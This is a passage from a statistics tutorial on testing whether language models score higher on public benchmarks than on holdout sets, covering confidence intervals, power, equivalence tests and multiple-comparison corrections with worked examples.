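The *Agresti-Caffo interval* is easier to compute by hand. It is the Wald interval computed after adding one right and one wrong answer to each set (*Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions*, 2023). The added answers move both accuracies slightly towards 50% and keep the standard error above zero.

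If a model gets 80 out of 100 right on the benchmark set and 67 out of 100 on the holdout set, the Wilson limits are 71.12% and 86.66% for the benchmark accuracy and 57.31% and 75.44% for the holdout accuracy. Newcombe's lower limit for the gap is 13 − √(8.88² + 8.44²) = 0.75 points. The Agresti-Caffo interval uses adjusted scores of 81/102 and 68/102.

| Interval for the gap | Lower limit (points) | Upper limit (points) |
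|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.90 | 25.10 |
| Newcombe | 0.75 | 24.76 |
| Agresti-Caffo | 0.69 | 24.80 |

The three intervals are nearly the same. Based on any of them, the gap is probably above zero but could be anywhere from 1 point to almost 25.

All three intervals exclude zero, although Fisher's test gave p = 0.054 for the same scores. They disagree with Fisher's test because they correspond to approximate tests like the z test, which gave p = 0.037. The interval that matches Fisher's test is for the *odds ratio*, the odds of a right answer on the benchmark set divided by the odds on the holdout set. The odds here are 80 to 20 and 67 to 33, so the ratio is 1.97. Its 95% interval just includes 1, the value for no difference. An analyst who reports a Fisher p-value beside a Newcombe interval should be ready to explain why they can disagree.

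Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, calculated exact coverage for the difference between two proportions. With 20 items in each set and true accuracies between 25% and 75%, average coverage was 93.4% for the Wald interval and 94.6% for Newcombe's. The Wald interval's coverage was below 95% for every pair of accuracies tested. With 45 items and a wider range of accuracies, its average coverage rose to 94.3%, but coverage for the worst pair was 91.6%. Its coverage is low partly because its formula underestimates the variance. When both sets have n items, the variance estimate is too low by a fraction of exactly 1/n on average, which is 5% with 20 items and 1% with 100.

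Mohammed also proposes an interval that has at least its stated coverage as long as the normal approximation holds. For each possible gap, it uses the largest standard error that any pair of accuracies with that gap could have. For 80% against 67%, it runs from −0.9 to 26.4 points and so includes zero. The interval is very conservative when a model does very well or very badly on both sets. With 45 items per set and true accuracies of 10% or, by symmetry, 90%, its coverage is 99.9%, against 96.6% for Newcombe's interval, and adding items does not reduce the excess. Mohammed recommends Newcombe's interval when analysts want coverage close to 95% and do not need a guarantee, which is the case in most comparisons of benchmark and holdout accuracy.

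Coverage alone is a poor guide to how useful an interval is. If a model gets everything right on both sets, with 41 items in each, the Wald interval for the gap runs from zero to zero, while Newcombe's runs from −8.6 to +8.6 points. If the true gap is zero, the Wald interval contains it and counts as a success, even though it doesn't show which other gaps are plausible. This helps to explain Mohammed's odd result that the Wald interval has 98.8% coverage with 20 items per set and a true accuracy of 5% on both, since some of those successes are zero-width intervals. If only the benchmark score is perfect, the Wald formula treats that score as exact and takes all its uncertainty from the holdout set.

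### The objection to the central limit theorem

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores follows a nearly normal distribution. Miller recommends standard errors based on this theorem for language model evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that these standard errors work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for the smaller, specialised ones that are becoming common.

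Their evidence comes from simulations in which the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have.

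Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for the 100-item result. The average combines small errors at middling accuracies with large ones near 0% and 100%. At a true accuracy of 50%, a Wald interval from 100 items has 94.3% coverage. At 98%, the model gets all 100 items right 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a point and misses the true accuracy, so coverage can't exceed 87%. Intervals also shrank to a point in real results that Bowyer and colleagues examined, from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

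The bootstrap did not solve the problem. It draws many new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies among them. When every observed answer is right, every answer in the new samples is also right, so the interval again has no width. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution improved coverage for the difference between two accuracies, but with very few items it produced intervals more than 100 percentage points wide.

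Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single accuracy. The Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the accuracy before seeing the answers. Theirs treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *S* right answers out of *N*, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

and the central 95% of it is the *credible interval*. For 41 right out of 41 it runs from 91.6% to 99.9%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

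To get an interval for the gap, the analyst draws a few thousand pairs of accuracies from the two updated distributions, subtracts within each pair, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. With scores of 80 and 67 out of 100, the interval is about 0.7 to 24.7 points. This is close to the Agresti-Caffo interval because a uniform prior has the same effect on each distribution's average as adding one right and one wrong answer, which is the Agresti-Caffo adjustment. The draws also give a probability of about 98% that the model's true accuracy is higher on the benchmark population, but this is not the probability of contamination.

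The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%, and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%. These results are better evidence for the method. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide for small sets, but their coverage was generally at least as good as that of intervals based on the central limit theorem.

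Arawjo ran further simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items, and the results support much of the case against the usual methods. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single accuracy and advises strongly against the bootstrap, which was overconfident nearly everywhere. Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about paired comparisons, such as two models on the same items. For these, an interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012 had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. The Bonett-Price interval is a Wald interval with a small adjustment to the counts of items that only one of the two models got right. Arawjo has not yet validated intervals for unpaired comparisons, so this criticism does not apply to the Bayesian interval for one model on two unrelated sets.

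Bowyer and colleagues don't name a number of items above which the central limit theorem is safe, because that number depends on the case. For accuracies of 80% and 67% on 100 items each, the Wald and Newcombe limits differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. The choice matters much more with 20 items, or when either accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Newcombe's interval needs only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the Wald interval even where it is adequate.

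### Drawing a confidence band

An interval describes one model. To show many models together, researchers often plot each model's benchmark accuracy on the horizontal axis and its holdout accuracy on the vertical axis. The two accuracies are equal on the diagonal, and models with inflated benchmark scores tend to fall below it. Chance also moves points off the diagonal, so the plot needs a confidence band to show how far. Haimes and colleagues drew one for TruthfulQA.

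The calculation starts from a model with no true gap and an expected accuracy of *p* on both sets. Its observed gap has an average of zero and a standard error of √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)). About 95% of the time, then, the gap will be no larger than

h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

in either direction. Shading the region within *h* of the diagonal, for every *p* from 0% to 100%, produces a band that is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

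| Items in each set | h at p = 50% | h at p = 80% | h at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 points | 15.7 points | 11.8 points |
| 100 | 13.9 points | 11.1 points | 8.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

When the sets differ in size, the smaller one largely determines the width. With 1,000 benchmark items and 100 holdout items, *h* is 10.3 points at 50% accuracy, and even unlimited benchmark items would only reduce it to 9.8 points.

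A real model has two observed accuracies and no known *p*, and which accuracy is used to calculate *h* can decide a close case. For the model that scored 80% and 67% on 100 items each, *h* is 11.1 points at 80%, which puts the 13-point gap outside the band, but 13.03 points at 67%, which puts it just inside. It is better to use the accuracy over both sets combined, 73.5%, where *h* is 12.2 points and the gap is slightly outside the band. This agrees with the z test, which pools the two sets in the same way.

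If the two sets are the same size, each value of *p* gives two points on the edges of a band drawn on this basis, where the accuracies average *p* and differ by *h*. When *p* is 73.5%, the points are (79.6%, 67.4%) and (67.4%, 79.6%). If the sets differ in size, the average must be weighted by the number of items in each set.

The normal approximation is poor near the corners of the plot, where the band is very narrow. With small sets, Fisher's test can define the band's edge instead. For each possible total of right answers, the analyst finds the smallest gap that gives a p-value below 0.05. With 147 right answers out of 200, a 13-point gap is inside this band and a 15-point gap is outside it.

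A band is centred on the diagonal and shows how far from it chance alone could move a model with no true gap. The range of true gaps that could have produced an observed gap is given by a confidence interval, which is centred on or near the observed gap. Readers need both, because a point just outside the band shows only that the model's true gap is unlikely to be zero, and the example model's true gap could still be as small as 1 point or as large as 24.

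### One model or all of them

The band above is *pointwise*, meaning that any one model chosen in advance has a 95% chance of falling inside it if the model has no true gap. The chance that all such models on the plot fall inside can be lower. Among 20 models with no true gap, one will fall outside on average. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one falling outside would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

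A *simultaneous* band contains all the models with no true gap at least 95% of the time. Šidák's method, which Arawjo recommends for sets of intervals, is one way to construct it. For 20 models, each of them must fall inside the band with probability 0.95^(1/20), or 99.74%, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02. With 100 items in each set and 50% accuracy, the half-width grows from 13.9 to 21.3 percentage points.

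Accuracy gaps are correlated across models evaluated on the same benchmark and holdout set, so false alarms tend to occur together. Šidák's band remains valid for normally distributed gaps with this correlation, but it can be wider than necessary. Other corrections for comparing many models can give narrower bands.

A pointwise band suits a developer asking about a single model named before the test. Someone who looks at a plot of 20 models and picks the one furthest from the diagonal needs a simultaneous band.

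### Adding two half-widths

Haimes and colleagues use a simpler bound in an appendix. They compute a 99.5% interval for the benchmark accuracy and another for the holdout accuracy, then add the half-widths. They use the sum as a 99% bound on the difference between the two observed scores when there is no true gap. Each interval misses the true accuracy at most 0.5% of the time, so the chance that either misses is at most 1%. When neither misses, the two errors together can't exceed the sum of the half-widths.

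This argument is valid even if the two scores are related, but for unrelated sets it gives a wider interval than necessary because it allows for both errors reaching their limits in opposite directions at once. Independent errors rarely do that, which is why their standard errors combine as the square root of a sum of squares. If both half-widths are *u*, adding them gives 2u, which is 41% wider than the √2 × u from the direct calculation at the same confidence level. The bound in the appendix is wider still because it also raises the confidence level of each interval from 99% to 99.5%. With 100 items per set and 50% accuracy, it allows a gap of 28.1 points, compared with 18.2 for a direct 99% calculation.

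For scores of 80% and 67% on 100 items each, the separate 95% half-widths are 7.8 and 9.2 points. Adding them gives about 17 points, which would make the 13-point gap look consistent with no difference. The half-width calculated directly for the gap is only 12.1 points, so the interval excludes zero. Readers who check whether two error bars overlap are in effect adding the half-widths, usually without realising it.

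Combining separate intervals for the two accuracies is still useful when a strict guarantee matters more than width. If each set's accuracy has a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval from lᵢ to uᵢ, the interval for the gap runs from l₁ − u₂ to u₁ − l₂. Its coverage is at least 95% for sets of any size, without a normal approximation, provided that the items within each set are independent.

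## What small question sets can and cannot show

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on the benchmark population and 75% on the holdout population. With 100 items in each set, a z test at the 5% level will find a significant drop only about 13% of the time. This is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The *minimum detectable gap* is the smallest true gap that a test detects with the chosen power. At 80% power, it is about 18 points when each set has 100 items and benchmark accuracy is 80%.

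### How many items a test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true accuracies on the two populations, δ the gap between them and p̄ their average, with *n* items in each set. The z test calls a gap significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if there were no true gap:

SE₀ = √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

The observed gap actually varies around δ, with a standard error of

SE₁ = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

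A normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a value 0.84 standard errors below its mean. For 80% power, the significance threshold therefore has to lie 0.84 × SE₁ below δ, which gives δ = 1.96 × SE₀ + 0.84 × SE₁. Solving for *n*:

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / δ²

*Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same formula for comparing two groups of patients. For a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the two terms in the numerator are 1.200 and 0.512. Squaring their sum gives 2.93, and dividing that by 0.1² gives 293.2, which rounds up to 294 items in each set. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* lists 295 for the same comparison.

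Fisher's test needs somewhat more items because it is conservative. A correction by Joseph Fleiss, which *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design* sets out for vaccine studies, approximates the increase. For sets of equal size it is

n′ = (n/4) × (1 + √(1 + 4/(nδ)))²

which adds roughly 2/δ items to each set.

| Drop from 80% accuracy | Items per set, z test | Items per set, Fisher's test |
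|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,510 | 6,610 |
| 5 points | 1,094 | 1,134 |
| 10 points | 294 | 313 |
| 13 points | 180 | 195 |
| 16 points | 123 | 135 |
| 20 points | 82 | 91 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example in which two models answer the same questions and the true difference is 3 points. When one model is tested on two unrelated sets, 1,000 items in each are only enough to detect a gap of about 5 points.

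A serious leak may produce a gap of only five percentage points. Suppose a model would score 80% without exposure, but a quarter of the benchmark items leaked and it now gets all of those right. Its benchmark accuracy rises to 85%, and detecting the difference takes 906 items in each set.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the sets have only a few dozen items. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation as a general method. The analyst assumes the true accuracies, generates thousands of sets of right and wrong answers, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. The *evalci* software library includes both methods.

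Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, used a similar normal approximation to plan tests that look for traces of contamination in a model's behaviour. The recommended number of items gave less power than planned in all nine cases they checked directly. Simulating the actual test corrected the estimates, though it tended to recommend too many items.

### The smaller set limits precision

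Researchers often compare a public benchmark of fixed size, perhaps thousands of items, with a holdout set they have to write themselves. A larger benchmark reduces only the first term in the variance of the accuracy gap, p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂.

With 100 holdout items and 88% accuracy, the holdout set alone contributes a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/100) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. Adding benchmark items cannot bring the standard error of the gap below that. If the model has similar accuracy on both sets, 100 benchmark items give a standard error of 4.6 points and a minimum detectable gap of roughly 13 points. Unlimited benchmark items would reduce the detectable gap only to about 9 points, the same improvement as doubling both sets to 200. When researchers divide a fixed number of items between the two sets, near-equal halves give the most precise comparison.

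Epoch AI's results for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, show the effect of set size on a single score. The model's accuracy was 38% (±3%) on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and 19% (±6%) on the 48 in Tier 4. Both margins follow from the formula for one standard error:

√(0.38 × 0.62/290) = 0.028

√(0.19 × 0.81/48) = 0.057

Anyone who reads "±6%" as a 95% interval will overestimate the precision. The score of 19% is 9 correct answers out of 48, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 32%. The margins also don't account for the connection failures that Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. These affected 10 of the 290 problems and 3 of the 48, so they could have lowered the two scores by up to 3.4 and 6.3 points respectively, in each case slightly more than one standard error.

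Tier 4 is harder by design, so the difference between 38% and 19% is no evidence of exposure. Comparing the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI has with the 20 it lacks gives a standard error of 11.5 points at 19% accuracy, so the minimum detectable gap is about 32 points. A model that scored 19% overall would reach that gap only by solving about a third of the exposed problems and none of the others.

### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

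Low power also distorts the gaps that a study finds. With 100 items in each set and accuracies near 80%, an observed gap has to be about 11.6 points to reach significance. If the true gap is 5 points, any significant gap in the right direction must be more than twice the true one.

The size of the average overstatement follows from the normal distribution. The observed gap has a mean of 5 points and a standard error of 5.9 points, so the threshold is 1.12 standard errors above the mean. With φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point, the average gap above the threshold is

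5 + 5.9 × φ(1.12)/(1 − Φ(1.12)) ≈ 14.5 points

The same calculation for other set sizes, again with true accuracies of 80% and 75%, gives:

| Items in each set | Power | Average significant gap | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 20.2 points | 4.0 |
| 100 | 13% | 14.5 points | 2.9 |
| 300 | 31% | 8.9 points | 1.8 |
| 1,094 | 80% | 5.6 points | 1.1 |

With 50 items in each set, about 6% of significant results would have the wrong sign, showing the model doing better on the holdout set. Statisticians call this a Type S (sign) error, and they call an exaggerated difference a Type M (magnitude) error.

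Card and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem for two models tested on the same items. They assumed that one model truly led by 2 points and that the two models agreed on 90% of items. With 500 items, power was about 25% and significant results overstated the lead by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

The bias arises when researchers publish only their significant gaps, or when other people repeat only the striking ones. If a researcher reports the gap whatever its p-value, the estimate is right on average, even with 50 items. The earlier example of 80% against 67% on 100 items each barely passes the z test. Anyone who heard about that 13-point gap because it was significant should expect the true gap to be smaller.

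Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed gap after the test, because the result is just the p-value in another form. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, since a true gap at the significance threshold would produce an observed gap above it half the time.

The same arithmetic can be used to judge whether a benchmark is large enough to distinguish models whose scores differ by a given amount. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) divides the number of items in a benchmark by the number needed to detect a difference of the published size with 80% power. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, two models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items. The difference was significant by one standard test (p = 0.049), but the benchmark had only about half the items needed to detect a difference of that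 size reliably.

### How common the problem is

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many tests in language processing were too small for the improvements that researchers were reporting. They examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that was then a standard benchmark, and estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each task could detect with 80% power. On three tasks, the average reported improvement was well below it:

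| Task | Items | Minimum detectable improvement | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

These thresholds are lower than those for a benchmark and a holdout set of the same sizes because the models answer the same items. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues had to estimate how often two models agreed, and by that estimate only 46% of the reported comparisons would have had adequate power. They suggested expanding MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

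Larger benchmarks still have this problem because the top models can have very similar scores. Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, and found that it had too few questions to distinguish four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models with 80% power. The same was true of 11 of 40 pairs on an older leaderboard.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other benchmarks may still be large enough for their purpose, but their papers don't give readers the means to check.

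*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied four benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. With 30 items and one judge, the minimum detectable difference between systems ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. On three of the four benchmarks, adding a second judge improved reliability more than any number of extra items could, because extra items don't remove the disagreement between judges about which systems are better.

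### Showing that a gap is small

Researchers often report a non-significant gap as "no difference", although the test may only have lacked the power to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Contamination tests can be misread in the same way, and Shihab and colleagues argue that "no evidence" means little unless the researchers also state the test's power.

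*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. An earlier version tested three judges and reported that wording had no effect on verdicts about factual accuracy. The paper had to withdraw that conclusion after testing 24 judges, because only four estimates were small enough to count as negligible.

*Equivalence testing* applies the harmless margin of a non-inferiority trial, here called *m*, in both directions. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least *m* in size. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the gap is +*m* or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −*m* or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the gap lies between −*m* and +*m*. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the procedure to Schuirmann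 and Westlake, and drug researchers use it to show that two formulations of a medicine have equivalent effects.

The procedure is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. The overall false positive rate stays at 5% because the true gap can't be both above +m and below −m.

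Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 benchmark items right (80%) and 152 of 200 holdout items right (76%), and the evaluators decided beforehand that gaps under 5 points were harmless. The standard error of the gap is 4.1 points.

| Question | Calculation | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | z = 4/4.14 = 0.97 | 0.33 | Not shown |
| Is the gap above −5 points? | z = (4 + 5)/4.14 = 2.17 | 0.015 | Shown |
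| Is the gap below +5 points? | z = (5 − 4)/4.14 = 0.24 | 0.40 | Not shown |

The 90% interval runs from −2.8 to 10.8 points, so it contains zero but extends well beyond the margin. The study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, so the evaluators should report it as inconclusive. The 200 items were too few to show equivalence, because even if the model had scored exactly 80% on both sets, the 90% interval would have extended 6.6 points to either side of zero.

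A very large study can find both a significant difference and equivalence within a set margin. If a model scores 80.0% on one set of 10,000 items and 78.8% on another, the p-value for a difference is 0.04 and the 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points. The gap is significantly different from zero and well within a 5-point margin.

When the true gap is zero, the number of items per set that gives an equivalence test 80% power is

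n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p)/m²

Both tests have to succeed, so the value 1.282 allows each a 10% chance of failing. At 80% accuracy and with no true gap, a 5-point margin requires 1,097 items in each set, and a 2-point margin requires 6,852. If the true gap is 2 points, a 5-point margin requires about 2,280 items in each set.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of this kind for comparing a model with a compressed copy on the same items, but uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. That gives each test 80% power, but only a 60% chance that both succeed. In one example, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 arithmetic problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. An 80% chance of both tests succeeding would require about 3,780.

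Evaluators have to fix the margin in advance, since once they have seen the interval they can always choose a margin that contains it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Many claims of equivalence have no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found no margin stated beforehand for any of them.

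### When more items are unaffordable

Builders of difficult benchmarks can reply that these numbers are unrealistic. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and that the hardest take days. Detecting a drop from 19% to 9% accuracy with 80% power would require 188 problems in each set, or 376 in all, more than the 350 in the whole original benchmark. Bean and colleagues also note that a smaller, well-designed set can measure the intended ability better than a larger one. They found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to obtain.

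The high cost of each item is a good reason to build small sets, but it does not reduce sampling error. Fifty excellent problems give the same standard error as fifty mediocre ones if the model has the same accuracy on both. The builders can limit their claims to those that fifty problems support.

Small question sets can reveal very large gaps in accuracy. With 50 items in each set, a z test has 80% power to detect a drop from 80% accuracy on the benchmark to about 54% on the holdout set. That would be enough to detect a model that had memorised most of a benchmark it could not otherwise solve, but not one that had gained 5 or 10 points from exposure.

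A small set can also rule out extreme values of a single accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro was correct in 9 of 48 attempts, so a true accuracy of 5% or 50% on such problems is implausible. On a very hard test, the most interesting result may be that a model can solve a problem at all, and one correct solution is enough to show this if the problem is new and hard to guess.

Small sets can also put an upper limit on how often a model fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers safety tests that look for harmful responses. A model with a true harmful response rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing none on 299 independent prompts, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% by the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that current test suites are large enough for common harms but far too small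 for rare, catastrophic ones.

Builders can detect smaller differences with the same questions by collecting several answers to each. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and two models, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Researchers can decide in advance which results rest on too few questions to test. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol that uses matched pairs of questions to measure whether models treat groups of people fairly, runs significance tests only on results pooled across subjects. For a single subject, with 30 to 40 pairs, it reports an interval without a test, and its software labels anything below 25 pairs an insufficient sample. Its designers raised the number of pairs that measure refusals from 30 to 50 after a power calculation, but they still describe that part as able to detect only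 strong asymmetries.

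## Testing many models at once

Testing 20 models for an accuracy gap gives 20 chances of a false alarm. If no model has a true gap and the tests are independent and exact at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, the same as the chance that at least one of 20 independent points falls outside a pointwise 95% band. The chance is lower with a conservative test. For example, Fisher's test has a false alarm rate of 2.4% with 147 right answers out of 200, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to 38%.

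In practice the tests are not independent, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

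An accuracy gap depends on whether models miss the same questions, which differs slightly from whether they choose the same wrong option. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated how strongly two models' scores would correlate if the questions were redrawn. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the correlation was about 0.5 for models from different providers and typically about 0.7 within a family of related models.

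If accuracy gaps have the same correlations, the 64% figure is too high. For 20 models with no true gaps and normally distributed results, the chances are:

| Correlation between gaps | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Dependence between tests does not change the false positive rate of any single test, so every row averages one false positive per study. When the correlation is high, fewer studies have false positives, but those that do tend to have several. Six significant gaps in one table may therefore all come from one unlucky draw of questions.

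### Three corrections

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six models and a 5% level, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive, at or below 5%.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

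The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst ranks the p-values from *m* tests from smallest to largest, then finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The results ranked 1 through *k* count as significant.

Suppose tests on six models give these p-values:

| Model | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
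|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five gaps are significant. Bonferroni leaves only A, Holm leaves A and B, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves A to D. Model C's gap is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg even though its p-value is above the threshold in its own row, because D's p-value is below the threshold for rank four.

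Holm is the better choice for a report that names individual models as having inflated scores, since wrongly naming even one is a serious mistake. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, which selects models for closer investigation, because a few false positives do little harm there.

Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence between the tests, but they are stricter than necessary when the gaps are strongly correlated. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common forms of positive dependence, but it limits only the average proportion of false positives among the flagged models. When the models are highly correlated, most screenings may contain no false positives and an occasional one many.

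If the items were randomly split into public and private sets, an analyst can account for the dependence between the models' results by shuffling the public and private labels among the items thousands of times, keeping all the models' answers to an item together. For each shuffle, the analyst records the largest accuracy gap across the models. A model's observed gap is significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of models, if it exceeds 95% of those maxima.

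The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst made, including unreported ones. *evalci* reanalyses published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. All eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking would be significant in an uncorrected z test, but three are not significant after Holm's correction for the 36 comparisons. Only total scores were available, so the reanalysis could not use a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

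The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about Australian clinical rules, which gives 378 pairs. Paired tests with Holm's correction found a significant difference in 154 of them. The difference between the leading model, with 92.7% accuracy, and one with 82.2% was not significant.

### Tests of a common trend

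A researcher may mainly want to know whether models in general do better on the benchmark set than on the holdout set, and care less about which models have a gap. Many small gaps in the same direction could be evidence that they do, even if no single gap is significant.

The *sign test* counts how many models have a positive gap. If there is no general trend and the models are independent, each sign is like a coin toss. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the gaps. It ranks the gaps by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The p-value is the probability that random signs would give a sum at least as extreme. This assumes that without a trend the gaps would be distributed symmetrically around zero.

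Suppose eight models have gaps of 6.1, 5.5, 4.8, 3.9, 3.0, 2.2, 1.7 and −0.9 points. Seven of the eight are positive, and the two-sided sign test gives p = 0.07. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the gaps. The only negative gap is the smallest in absolute value, so the negative ranks add up to 1. Only two of the 256 possible sign patterns give a sum of 0 or 1, so the two-sided p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

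Both tests assume that the models are independent, and can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose each model's gap is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a part of its own, and that all these parts are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance. The correlation between any two gaps is then 0.5. A gap is positive when the model's own part is greater than minus the shared part. With 28 models, minus the shared part and the models' own parts are 29 draws from the same distribution, so minus the shared part is equally likely to have any rank among them. The number of positive gaps is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 28.

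With 28 models, the sign test is significant when 8 or fewer, or 20 or more, do better on the benchmark than on the holdout set. If the models are independent, this happens by chance 3.6% of the time. If their gaps have a correlation of 0.5, all 29 possible counts are equally likely and 18 of them are significant, so it happens 62% of the time. On MCP-Atlas, 19 of 20 models did better on the public half of a random split. The sign test gives p = 0.00004, but if the gaps had a correlation of 0.5, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 19% of the time.

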